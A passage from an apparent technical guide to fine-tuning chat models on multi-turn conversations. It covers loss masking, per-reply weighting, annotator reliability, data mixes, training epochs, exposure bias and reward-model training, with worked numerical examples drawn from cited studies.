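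In a last experiment, the researchers swapped neighbouring exchanges in the selected conversations and measured again how consistently entities carried over. The score fell only from 0.599 to 0.596, and from 0.614 to 0.602 in the fifth of conversations that relied most on earlier turns. Either the measure is insensitive to order, or many of the selected conversations would make nearly as much sense with their exchanges reordered. If the conversations are the problem, no selection method can find enough connected ones in this pool, and the developer has to create them.

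### When some annotators are more reliable than others

Filters treat a bad reply as an isolated event, but some people make far more mistakes than others. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate each annotator's reliability while fine-tuning the model. Their method needs only a record of who gave which label, and no correct answers. It treats every label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

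P(label) = β × P(the model predicts that label) + (1 − β) / K

K is the number of possible labels, and β is the annotator's reliability, from 0 to 1. Training adjusts β and the model together to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Suppose there are four labels and the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.6. With β at 0.9 the formula gives 0.565, and with β at 0.1 it gives 0.285, most of which comes from the guessing term. A label from the more reliable annotator therefore affects the model's prediction about four and a half times as strongly.

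The method beat every alternative in all 12 comparisons on three sets of crowd-labelled text with very uneven annotators, by 2.9 points on average. In spotting personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions, with one label per comment, its accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 84.7% for ordinary fine-tuning and 96.3% for training on correct labels. Majority voting sometimes did worse than training on every label without a vote. In classifying comments as toxic, neutral or healthy, it scored 66.6%, compared with 70.8% for training on every label.

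These gains are probably larger than a developer would normally see, because the researchers built each pool from the annotators who agreed most and least with the correct labels. On a fourth set, labelled by trained raters of similar quality, the method made almost no difference. A developer who has already screened and trained a team would probably see a result closer to that one.

REALM also can't yet weigh demonstrations, because it needs a fixed list of labels and a written reply has no obvious equivalent of a random guess. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested it only on models of up to 780 million parameters, which are very small by current standards. The method might still help with reviewers, whose verdicts (approve, fix or send back) form a fixed list. Even without it, a developer who records who wrote each demonstration can reread more of the work from writers whose replies reviewers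 often send back.

### Human-written or model-written

There is little dispute now that model-written replies cost less than human ones. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes the conversion of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, to read single bytes instead of tokens. Its developers had the original model write more than 300,000 turns of general dialogue, only a small part of which the converted model was trained to imitate. They also took 7,836 public coding sessions, kept the human requests, and had the model answer every turn again, twice. Human replies would have been a worse fit whatever they cost, because the converted model was meant to keep its own way of speaking.

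People and models are more evenly matched on style. For LIMA, researchers worked hard to write 200 replies in one voice, whereas a single model's replies share a voice automatically. But they also repeat the model's bad habits, which in Meta's case included too many emojis and exclamation marks. People are still the better source when the developer wants a manner that chatbots lack. *TeachLM* (2025) fine-tuned leading models on real tutoring conversations. The models then talked less, asked fewer but more open questions, and found out more about the student before teaching. They improved on all six of the study's measures, but the main tests used a simulated student, and team members played the students in the human check.

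Demonstrations written by people contain mistakes, but these do less harm than one might expect. *Humanizing Automated Programming Feedback* (2025) describes fine-tuning two small models on comments that students had written about code. Some of the comments were wrong, but Llama 3 8B still gave more accurate feedback after fine-tuning than it had with a carefully designed prompt, and it sounded more like a student. The result may not hold for a stronger model, which starts out more accurate and so could be made worse by students' errors.

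A model's mistakes are harder to filter out when the judge is a similar model, because the judge may make the same mistakes. Running the code, or giving a specialist time to look up the answer, avoids this problem. Model-written demonstrations are therefore safest in code and maths, and riskiest in subjects where the only check is another model's assessment.

The best argument for using human writers is that if the model never produces a good reply, there is none to select. After training its model on synthetic tool-use data, Meta had annotators work on situations that were still difficult, such as tasks with more than three tool steps and searches that returned nothing useful. Linguists and native speakers also wrote some of its data for other languages. They contributed only 2.4% of that data, but their share consisted mostly of open-ended requests like those of real users. Meta largely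 avoided machine translation for these languages because it can produce stilted language and carry over assumptions from English-speaking cultures.

However, people can't write every missing demonstration. Meta found it impractical to have them write demonstrations about very long documents because reading the documents was too slow and tedious, so it used models for nearly all of that data. An outsider also couldn't have written Beam's abstentions without knowing which questions Beam could answer. A developer with a small budget for human writing could sample a dozen replies to each context and ask a person to write one only when all twelve fail.

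## Supervised fine-tuning on whole conversations

Once a developer has chosen the demonstrations, SFT uses them to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A conversation has several replies to learn from, unlike a single-turn demonstration, so the developer also has to decide which replies count in training and by how much.

### The loss and the mask

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the demonstrated text, and training changes the weights to lower it. For one conversation, it is:

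L(θ) = −(1/N) × Σₜ mₜ × log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

- θ stands for the model's weights.
- xₜ is the token at position t, and x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ are all the tokens before it.
- p is the probability that the model gives to the token xₜ after reading the earlier ones.
- log is the natural logarithm, which is 0 for a probability of 1 and negative for anything less. The minus sign at the front makes the loss positive.
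- mₜ is the mask, which is 1 for tokens the model should learn to write and 0 for the rest.
- Σₜ means adding up the results for every position t.
- N is the number of tokens with a mask of 1, so the loss is an average.

A token to which the model assigns a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the summed loss, one with 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with 0.01 adds 4.61. Training therefore pushes the model most strongly on the demonstration tokens to which it assigned the lowest probability.

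Suppose a user asks which herbs will grow on a balcony that gets almost no direct sun (30 tokens). The assistant recommends a few (200 tokens). The user asks for a month-by-month plan (20 tokens), and the assistant writes one (400 tokens). With ordinary loss masking, the 50 user tokens get a mask of 0 and the 600 assistant tokens get a mask of 1. The user tokens add nothing to the loss, but they remain in the context. The model can better predict a plan for growing mint and parsley if it takes the lack of sun into account, so training still teaches it to use the first message.

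Tool results usually get a mask of 0 as well, so that the model isn't trained to write results that only the tool can supply. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), a study of models that use tools to examine images, trains only on the assistant's reasoning, tool calls and answers.

The user's words can be masked because an assistant doesn't need to write them, but the evidence for masking is mixed. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) reports two training runs on the same 30,000 synthetic examples. The average score was 39.4 when the prompts counted towards the loss and 38.7 when they didn't. Without English and French, the averages were 31.8 and 29.7. Training on prompts may help a model learn a language it has seldom seen. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) proposes adjustable weights for prompt and response tokens, which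 ordinary masking sets to 0 and 1 respectively. The choice would hardly matter in the balcony conversation, since the user wrote only 7.7% of the tokens.

### How much each reply counts

The formula above averages over tokens, but a developer can also average within each reply first, or train on the last reply alone.

| Method | Weight of the 200-token reply | Weight of the 400-token reply | Weight of each token in the shorter reply | Weight of each token in the longer reply |
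|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token averaging | 33.3% | 66.7% | 1/600 | 1/600 |
| Reply averaging | 50% | 50% | 1/400 | 1/800 |
| Last reply only | 0% | 100% | 0 | 1/400 |

Token averaging is a sensible default when someone has checked every reply and the long ones are long for a good reason. *Jais 3* describes averaging over all the trained tokens in each update, so a conversation's weight is proportional to how much the assistant wrote. Short replies therefore get very little weight. If the same batch also contains a conversation whose only reply is a 20-token clarifying question, that question gets 3.2% of the weight.

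Reply averaging would give the question a third of the weight, which makes sense if the developer wants the model to learn when to ask. *Megrez2 Technical Report* (2025) calls this method turn-level loss and credits it with a significant gain in accuracy, especially in complex multi-turn conversations. Reply averaging also magnifies any fault in a short reply, because each token in that reply counts for more. Averaging over whole conversations would give the question half the weight. Suh and colleagues object that this gives long conversations too little influence.

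*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, warns that when two runs differ only in how they average the loss, one can drift towards concise answers and the other towards rambling. In SFT the replies are fixed, so the choice of averaging mainly affects which replies the model copies most closely.

Training on the last reply alone is right when the earlier replies aren't fit to imitate, for example because they come from a log or contain a deliberate mistake, but it wastes earlier replies that are good. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes both approaches, each used for a different version of one model. The version that answers directly learns from every assistant turn. The version that reasons first learns only from the final turn and its reasoning, but the developers split each conversation into as many as five training examples, each ending at a different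 reply. Split this way, the balcony conversation would become one example of 230 tokens and another of 650. The model would learn from both replies but would have to process 880 tokens instead of 650.

### Chat markers, packing and truncation

The mask must match the chat template. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) gives a template for a small model in which user and assistant messages end with the same marker. The marker after each assistant reply needs a mask of 1, or the model isn't trained to stop. The label that opens the reply can have a mask of 0, because the software supplies it.

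Conversations vary in length, and filling the short ones with blank tokens wastes computation, so developers often pack several into one long sequence. For Jais 3, each sequence had 131,072 tokens and each update used 32 sequences. One pass through the 22.2 million examples took 40.8 billion tokens, or roughly 1,800 per example, so an average sequence held about 70 examples.

Packing can let one user's details leak into another's conversation. When Suh and colleagues trained their user simulator, they put a separator between conversations and never split one across two sequences, but they didn't stop the model from attending to earlier conversations in the same sequence. A developer can block this with an attention mask, which controls which other tokens each token can attend to and is separate from the loss mask. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes packing that preserves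 the boundaries between conversations. *Packing Analysis* (2024) warns that packing a dataset of only single-turn conversations can significantly lower scores on tests that put worked examples in the prompt.

A conversation that exceeds the maximum sequence length has to be shortened. If the limit were 512 tokens, the balcony conversation would be 138 tokens too long. Cutting from the start would remove the user's remark about the sun, so the model would learn to write a plan for shade without the reason for it in the context. Cutting from the end would remove the last months of the plan and its end marker. Dropping the whole second exchange would remove more text but leave a complete demonstration.

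### Ghost Attention in Llama 2

In 2023, Meta found that early versions of its Llama 2 chat model forgot a standing instruction after a few turns. Its remedy, Ghost Attention, used the model's own replies and a loss mask. Suppose the instruction is to speak in French:

1. The developers take an existing conversation and add "Speak in French" to every user message.
2. The latest chat model replies to this version. It rarely forgets the instruction, because each message repeats it.
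3. The developers delete the instruction from every user message except the first.
4. They fine-tune the model on the result, with a mask of 0 on all tokens from earlier turns, including the assistant's.

The model wrote the final reply with a reminder of the instruction and now has to learn to produce it without one. The earlier assistant messages are masked from the loss because they may not follow the instruction. For example, if the instruction is to reply in French and an earlier assistant message is in English, training on that message would teach the model to ignore the instruction.

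Meta drew the instructions from hobbies, languages and public figures, sometimes combining them. It shortened half of the instructions, for example from "Always act as Napoleon from now" to "Figure: Napoleon".

In a human evaluation, annotators gave the model a hobby or persona and later asked about it. Without Ghost Attention, the model answered correctly every time at turn 2, 10% of the time at turn 4 and never at turn 6. With it, the model was always right, even at turn 20. But asking "What is your favorite hobby?" is an easy test, since the question refers to the instruction. Maintaining a persona while answering a question about tax would be harder. Meta noted that the method didn't teach the model to handle an instruction that changes partway through, which is one of the skills Beam's multi-turn instruction data was designed to teach.

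### Giving less weight to unreliable conversations

Masking works when the developer knows which replies are bad. Du, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *ReSURE*, try to find them during training by looking for unusually high losses. Later turns tend to be harder to predict, so the method compares each training example only with others that have the same number of turns. It keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the loss for each group and sets a threshold at one standard deviation above the mean. Any example over the threshold gets this weight:

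weight = exp(−(loss − threshold) / threshold)

If the mean loss for four-turn conversations is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.3, the threshold is 1.5. A conversation with a loss of 2.1 gets a weight of 0.67, and one with a loss of 3.0 gets 0.37. A minimum weight ensures that every example still contributes to training, and flagged examples don't update the running mean or standard deviation.

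Du and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which was already a chat model, on six public datasets. GPT-4 graded its answers out of 10 on an extended version of MT-Bench, a multi-turn test. The model scored 6.64 before this fine-tuning.

| Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | ReSURE |
|---|---|---|
| M2Lingual | 6.65 | 6.71 |
| ChatAlpaca | 5.99 | 6.76 |
| UltraChat | 6.22 | 6.76 |
| ShareGPT | 5.80 | 6.83 |
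| WildChat | 6.74 | 6.72 |
| OpenAssistant | 5.48 | 6.83 |

ReSURE helped mostly by preventing harm. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model clearly worse on four of the six datasets, while ReSURE made it slightly better on all six. First discarding the quarter of the data that a reward model scored lowest raised the ChatAlpaca results to 6.68 for ordinary fine-tuning and 7.35 for ReSURE.

It isn't clear that the weighting causes ReSURE's gains. On ChatAlpaca, ReSURE still scored 6.70 without the running statistics and with all examples weighted equally, so the weighting accounts for only 0.06 of its 0.77-point lead over ordinary fine-tuning. The rest must come from other differences in training, perhaps the initial phase on 640 high-quality dialogues. On Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 picked the answers from ordinary fine-tuning more often than those from ReSURE.

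A high loss is also inherently ambiguous, since it can mean that a reply is wrong or that it teaches something new. For example, a good clarifying question will have a very high loss under a model that always answers immediately. A developer could use the same statistics to choose conversations for a person to reread, instead of automatically reducing their weight.

### Why a mixture needs two measures

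Reflection AI reports the share of traces and the share of tokens for each kind of data in the SFT mixture for Beam's alignment teacher, the specialist trained on conversation and safety. Dividing the token share by the trace share gives the average length of each kind of trace, relative to the average for the whole mixture.

| Data | Share of traces | Share of tokens | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|
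| Shared with Beam's agentic specialist | 57.96% | 56.18% | 0.97 |
| Collaboration with users and tool use | 17.33% | 9.99% | 0.58 |
| Multi-turn interactions | 15.10% | 24.53% | 1.62 |
| Questions about long documents | 3.78% | 8.56% | 2.26 |
| Multi-turn instruction following | 2.83% | 0.51% | 0.18 |
| Knowing when to abstain | 0.91% | 0.03% | 0.03 |

The average multi-turn interaction is therefore about nine times as long as the average instruction-following trace (1.62 divided by 0.18). There are 5.3 times as many multi-turn interactions, and together they contain 48 times as many tokens.

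The table also gives a rough idea of actual lengths. The long-document tasks have inputs of at least 16,000 tokens. If the token shares include inputs, traces average at least 7,000 tokens across the whole mixture, more than 11,000 for multi-turn interactions, and more than 1,200 for instruction following.

The share of traces shows how often a kind of situation appears in the training data, while the share of tokens is closer to its influence on training when the loss is averaged over tokens. Neither is exact, because a trace about a long document may consist mostly of masked text, so the developer should also count the tokens that the model trains on. A small share can be deliberate, as with the abstentions, which were included only to get reinforcement learning started.

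### TurnWise: a paired test of multi-turn ability

The shares of data in a training mix don't show whether the data helped. A low score on a multi-turn test can mean that a model handles conversation badly or that the tasks are hard for it. TurnWiseEval, the benchmark that Graf and colleagues built alongside their training data, separates the two by giving the model the same request with and without a preceding conversation.

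Each test ends with an instruction from AlpacaEval, such as describing, as a sports commentator, the winning play of a championship game. In the multi-turn version, the user has already asked related questions, such as one about memorable plays in sports history. The conversations have up to eight user turns, and GPT-4 wrote the earlier assistant replies, so every model sees the same history. GPT-4.1 judges which of two final answers is better.

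The benchmark produces two scores. The absolute score compares the model's multi-turn answer with GPT-4's single-turn answer and corrects for length. The self-comparison score compares the model's multi-turn answer with its own single-turn answer, so 50% would mean that the conversation made no difference. GPT-5 Chat had an absolute score of 83.5 but a self-comparison score of only 40.2, so even a strong model tended to answer worse after a conversation. Qwen 3 8B had a self-comparison score of 53.2, which suggests that the earlier turns helped it slightly.

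The final request always makes sense by itself. The benchmark therefore measures whether a conversation distracts the model, but it can't detect whether the model has forgotten a constraint or ignored a correction.

Graf and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 7B, starting from the SFT version of its Instruct model. They continued SFT on new multi-turn conversations in one set of runs, and in the other used DPO with multi-turn pairs added to Olmo 3's full preference data. The preferred replies came from GPT-4.1 or Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected ones from much weaker models. In the table, TurnWiseData builds a conversation history in front of an existing prompt, and self-talk has a model play the user. IFEval tests whether a reply follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and MMLU tests knowledge.

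| Training | Absolute | Self-comparison | AlpacaEval | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SFT model | 10.0 | 30.1 | 23.9 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| SFT on 10,000 from TurnWiseData | 24.1 | 42.9 | 25.1 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| SFT on 10,000 from both methods | 20.7 | 41.9 | 25.6 | 72.8 | 63.2 |
| SFT on 20,000 from both methods | 22.2 | 42.7 | 24.8 | 75.6 | 62.7 |
| DPO without multi-turn data | 37.4 | 35.0 | 42.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
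| DPO with 10,000 from TurnWiseData | 39.1 | 41.2 | 43.8 | 81.5 | 68.3 |
| DPO with 10,000 from both methods | 38.7 | 40.9 | 44.9 | 83.2 | 68.1 |
| DPO with 20,000 from both methods | 43.4 | 44.2 | 44.7 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

SFT on 10,000 conversations raised the self-comparison by 12.8 points but lowered IFEval by 4.6 and MMLU by 5.3. DPO with 20,000 raised it by 9.2 without lowering either score. AlpacaEval, which uses the same requests without a history, rose slightly in both cases, which suggests that the self-comparison didn't improve because single-turn answers had become worse.

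### What else could explain the gains

Part of the gain is unrelated to multi-turn conversation. Graf and colleagues repeated the training with the added conversations from both methods cut to one user turn.

| Added data | Self-comparison after SFT | IFEval after SFT | Self-comparison after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 81.3 | 35.0 |
| At most 1 user turn | 40.2 | 73.0 | 38.9 |
| At most 2 | 43.5 | 76.3 | 41.6 |
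| At most 4 | 41.8 | 75.6 | 42.9 |
| At most 8 | 41.9 | 72.8 | 40.9 |

SFT on single-turn data alone improved results by 10.1 points, compared with 11.8 for full conversations, so much of the improvement must come from additional chat data or from imitating a stronger model. The absolute score is better evidence for using conversations. It rose from 10.0 to 16.9 with single turns and to 20.7 with up to eight. After SFT, two user turns were about as good as eight. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

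The single-turn data also lowered IFEval and MMLU, so the extra turns can't be the main reason for those losses. Graf and colleagues suspect that SFT depends more than DPO on the quality of the model that wrote the replies, because SFT copies the replies directly while DPO learns from the difference between two replies. They recommend preference training or a strong model to write the replies. But the data mix also differed. The SFT runs continued training on the new conversations, while the DPO runs combined the new pairs with all the usual preference data, and the new pairs made up less than 5% of the mix in some cases. SFT might have lowered the scores less if it had included older data. Jais 3's developers devoted a quarter of their SFT tokens to material from the previous stage of training to limit such losses.

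The test also resembles the training data, since both consist of synthetic questions on a related theme followed by a request that makes sense on its own. GPT-4.1 judged the answers and also wrote some of the training replies, so it may have rewarded a style that the model learned from it. The experiment supports adding some multi-turn data, especially to preference training, but a developer should confirm the gain with real users' conversations and a different judge.

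### How many times to repeat the data

An epoch is one pass through all the training data. After several epochs, a model may overfit, which means it memorises the demonstrations instead of learning something it can use elsewhere. The usual warning sign is a rising validation loss, which is the loss on examples kept out of training.

OpenAI saw this warning after one epoch when it trained InstructGPT's SFT models, but it continued for 16 because reward model scores and human preferences kept improving. It then chose the final models by reward score instead of validation loss. Validation loss can rise while answers improve, because a request has many good answers and the loss is measured against only one. If the demonstration says "Mint copes well with shade" and the model would write "Mint grows happily in shade", the model's answer is just as useful, but the loss rises as the model assigns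 more probability to its own wording. The models that OpenAI used to begin reinforcement learning were trained for only two epochs, with 10% pretraining data mixed in.

More recent studies have conflicting results on training for multiple epochs. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3 and Llama models on four companies' datasets. Validation loss began to rise after about two epochs, answer quality didn't improve with further passes, and general instruction following got worse. New examples lowered the loss but didn't make it safe to train for more epochs.

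In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for long reasoning demonstrations. They kept the number of training updates at 51,200 and varied how many examples those updates covered. The table shows average accuracy on two years of a mathematics competition and a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Epochs | Examples | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
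|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Repetition helped partly because it taught the models to finish their answers. After one epoch on the largest set, Olmo 3 7B completed 24% of its answers within the 30,000-token limit, compared with 89% after 32 epochs. Demonstrations with wrong final answers worked about as well as correct ones, which also suggests that the models were learning the form of an answer more than its content. However, the smallest model got worse after 8 epochs.

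O'Neill and colleagues tested narrow business tasks, while Kopiczko and colleagues kept only the first turn of each example and started with base models that had to learn how to end a long chain of reasoning, so neither result transfers directly to conversation. A reasonable approach is to save the model after each epoch, have it continue some unseen conversations, and choose the version with the best replies among those whose scores on general tests haven't dropped. Loss is still useful for comparing similar runs, since O'Neill and colleagues found that it tracked quality within one model, dataset and training method, but not across model families.

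### Clean contexts in training, flawed ones in use

In SFT, the model always continues from the demonstration's text. If it would have recommended basil for the dark balcony, the loss penalises that prediction, but the model still predicts the next token from text that correctly recommends mint. In use, the model's recommendation of basil stays in the conversation. When the user asks for a monthly plan, the model has to continue from its own mistake, and it may produce twelve months of advice on a plant that won't grow there.

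This mismatch is called exposure bias. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that SFT treats every example as expert work, which teaches the model that everything before the current token is correct. The model then gets no practice recovering from errors.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, estimate how badly such errors can accumulate. Their analysis concerns reinforcement learning on fixed conversation histories, but SFT uses fixed histories too. Suppose that at each turn the model's choice of reply differs from the reference policy's by an amount ε. A difference at the first turn can affect every turn after it, while one at the last turn can affect only that turn. Over H turns, the total loss of reward is at most:

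R × ε × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = R × ε × H(H + 1) / 2

R is the largest possible reward for a single turn. The sum is 10 for four turns and 36 for eight, so doubling the length of the conversation multiplies the worst case by 3.6. The total available reward also doubles, so the worst case grows by a factor of only 1.8 as a share of that total. This worst case is an upper limit, and a model that detects its mistakes will do much better.

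The damage probably depends on how much a reply relies on the ones before it. When Graf and colleagues repeated their test with earlier assistant turns from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the scores changed by no more than about two points, but the final requests in that test don't depend on the history. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, where later messages completed an earlier request, models often built on their own premature answers and went wrong.

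A developer can close some of the gap by letting the model write the earlier replies and having a person or a stronger model write the next one. If the model has recommended basil, the demonstration might continue like this:

> I shouldn't have suggested basil, as it needs far more sun than your balcony gets. Here's a plan for mint and parsley instead.

The recommendation of basil gets a mask of 0 and the correction gets a mask of 1, so the model learns to correct the kind of mistake it really makes without learning to make it. The training data also needs many conversations in which the earlier reply was right, or the model may learn to apologise for good advice.

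## Using demonstrations to build a reward model

SFT can only make a model more likely to write replies that already exist. Once the policy writes its own replies, few match any demonstration, so the developer needs a way to score them. Reward models usually learn to score replies from comparisons. Demonstrations can also help train them, but each way of using demonstrations relies on a different assumption about their quality.

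### The pairwise loss

Suppose a user says their flight lands at 14:10 and they have a suitcase to collect. Two messages later, the user asks which train to book. One reply recommends the 15:40, and the other the 14:25, which leaves no time to collect the suitcase. An annotator prefers the first reply, and the reward model currently scores it 2 and the other 1.

The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, converts these scores into a predicted preference. Each reply has a strength of exp(r), where r is its score, and its chance of winning is its share of the combined strength:

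P(first reply preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

The strengths here are 7.39 and 2.72, so the predicted preference for the first reply is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r₁) gives the same formula in terms of the gap between the scores:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

The loss is −log P, where P is the probability of the choice that the annotator actually made. In this case it is 0.31.

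| Score gap in favour of the preferred reply | Predicted preference | Loss | Push on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last column is 1 − P, the slope of the loss, which determines how hard training pushes the two scores apart. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly have a large effect on training, while pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost none.

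A ranking of K replies contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so InstructGPT's rankings of four to nine replies gave 6 to 36 pairs each. The pairs from one ranking are far from independent, since they all come from one person's judgment of the same texts. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all rankings into one dataset, each reply in a ranking of nine could appear in eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. They then put all the pairs from a prompt into one batch element and averaged their losses. With this change, the model processed each reply only once and predicted unseen comparisons much better. Averaging also keeps a ranking of nine from counting six times as much as a ranking of four.

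In a test that split annotators into five groups, reward models predicted the preferences of annotators in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a much higher score wasn't realistic.

### Large and small preferences

The basic loss treats a narrow preference like an overwhelming one. Llama 2's annotators also recorded how much better the chosen reply was, and Touvron and colleagues used this to add a margin, m:

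loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂ − m))))

With a margin of 1, a score gap of 1 gives a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.31, and the gap has to reach 2 to bring the loss back to 0.31. Larger margins for clearer preferences therefore train the model to score those replies further apart. Meta found that this improved its helpfulness model, especially on clear-cut pairs, but dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the margin made less difference with more data.

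Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The table shows how often each model agreed with annotators, the helpfulness model on helpfulness comparisons and the safety model on safety comparisons. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time.

| Annotator's view of the chosen reply | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
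| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

These models were good at spotting clear failures but barely better than chance at choosing between two similar replies. Touvron and colleagues consider the clear cases the most important for improving the policy. People also agree less about similar replies, so some errors in the lower rows reflect differences of taste.

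### Starting weights and the zero point

Demonstrations can affect the reward model before it is trained on any comparisons. InstructGPT's reward model started from an SFT model, and Meta started Llama 2's from a chat model so that the reward model would have the same knowledge as the policy. If the policy has learned that the airport's station is a shuttle ride from the terminal and the reward model hasn't, the reward model may give a higher score to a confident reply that ignores the shuttle.

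This starting point isn't essential. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes the chipmaker NVIDIA's public dataset of rated replies. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained reward models on it directly from base models, and the larger one chose the better reply 92.0% of the time on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 comparisons. That was the highest published score in June 2024.

Demonstrations can also set the zero point of the reward scale. The pairwise loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change it. Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward scores so that the annotators' demonstrations averaged zero. If the demonstrations average 4.6, two replies that scored 5.2 and 4.1 would score 0.6 and −0.5 after the shift. The difference is still 1.1, so the model still predicts a 75% preference for the first reply, and all rankings stay the same.

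A positive score doesn't necessarily mean that a reply is better than a typical demonstration. Wang and colleagues point out that adding a different amount to the scores for each prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a reward model could give every reply about trains three extra points and fit its comparisons equally well. To find out whether a reply is better than the demonstration, a developer has to score both in the same context.

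HelpSteer2's reward models avoid this ambiguity by predicting ratings instead of preferences. Annotators rated each reply from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the models learned to predict all five ratings. A 3 for helpfulness should mean the same quality on any prompt, if annotators use the scale consistently.

### Demonstrations as the better reply

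The most direct use of a human-written reply is to rank it against others. When Llama 3's annotators edited a reply they had chosen, the order became edited, chosen, rejected, which gives three pairs. Suppose the chosen reply recommends the 15:40 but says the 50-minute journey takes 20 minutes, and the annotator corrects the duration. The edited and chosen replies differ in one fact, so the pair gives the reward model a fairly precise signal about what was wrong. But such close pairs are also the hardest for reward models to rank, and someone should check that the edit is an improvement.

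A developer with demonstrations but no comparisons can sample a reply from the model for each context and label it as worse than the demonstration. This takes little effort, but it assumes that the demonstration is always better. That assumption was already unsafe when Meta found that samples from its Llama 2 SFT model were often competitive with its annotators' replies. If the sample were better in 30% of cases, those labels would be wrong, and the errors would probably be concentrated among the easiest requests, where the model would do best.

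HelpSteer2 does not assume that human replies are better than model replies. People at Scale AI wrote 5.9% of its 21,362 replies, or about 1,260, and models wrote the rest. The two replies to each prompt always came from different sources. At least three annotators rated each reply, so a human reply could score lower than the model reply it was paired with.

### Scoring against a reference reply

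A demonstration can also serve as a model answer for the scorer to consult. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, introduced POLAR, a reward model that reads the prompt, a reference reply and a candidate reply together. Its training has two stages:

1. The model sees three replies to one prompt, two from the same language model and one from a different one. It uses the pairwise loss to learn to give the two replies from the same model a higher joint score than the mixed pair.
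2. One language model writes three replies to a prompt, and people rank them. With the best reply as the reference, POLAR learns to score the second-best above the worst.

When scoring a candidate, the reward model uses a demonstration as the reference. The candidate scores higher the more closely it matches the demonstration in the ways that people cared about in the second stage.

The researchers tested POLAR by giving it people's favourite reply to a question as the reference and having it choose between their second and third favourites. The version with 7 billion parameters beat a conventional reward model ten times its size by 5.8 percentage points on average. The researchers tested the conventional models with and without the reference and reported the better result, but those models had not been trained to use one.

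Another experiment measured how much the reference and the first training stage each helped. The researchers used several reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy and averaged its results on 20 tests.

| How the policy was trained | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 56.5 |
| SFT on the reference replies | 56.4 |
| Conventional reward model, without references | 59.7 |
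| Reward model with references, second stage only | 60.8 |
| POLAR, both stages | 63.2 |

The references added about one point to the conventional method, and the first stage added more than two. SFT on the same references didn't help, so demonstrations may still be useful for scoring even when training a model to copy them doesn't improve it. The main risk is that a reference shows only one good answer. If it recommends the 15:40 train, a candidate that suggests a cheaper coach at 15:30 may get a lower score for being different.

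### Inferring a reward from demonstrations alone

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain the behaviour in the demonstrations, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li et al., 2024) applies the inverse method to SFT data, using no human comparisons.

They assume that the policy seeks a high reward, r, but pays a KL penalty of strength β for moving away from a reference model. The best policy under those conditions has a known form:

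π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the context, y is a reply, π_ref is the reference model's probability for that reply, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are three possible replies, one of which is the demonstration, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. If r/β is 2 for the demonstration and 0 for the others, the policy gives the demonstration a probability of 79% and each of the others about 11%. SFT taken to its limit would give the demonstration 100%, even though the other two replies may also be good.

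The next step is to find the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable under this policy. Raising all the scores equally achieves nothing, because Z(x) grows to match. The gradient, which shows how to change the reward model's weights, is on average:

(1/β) × (∇r(x, y) − ∇r(x, ỹ))

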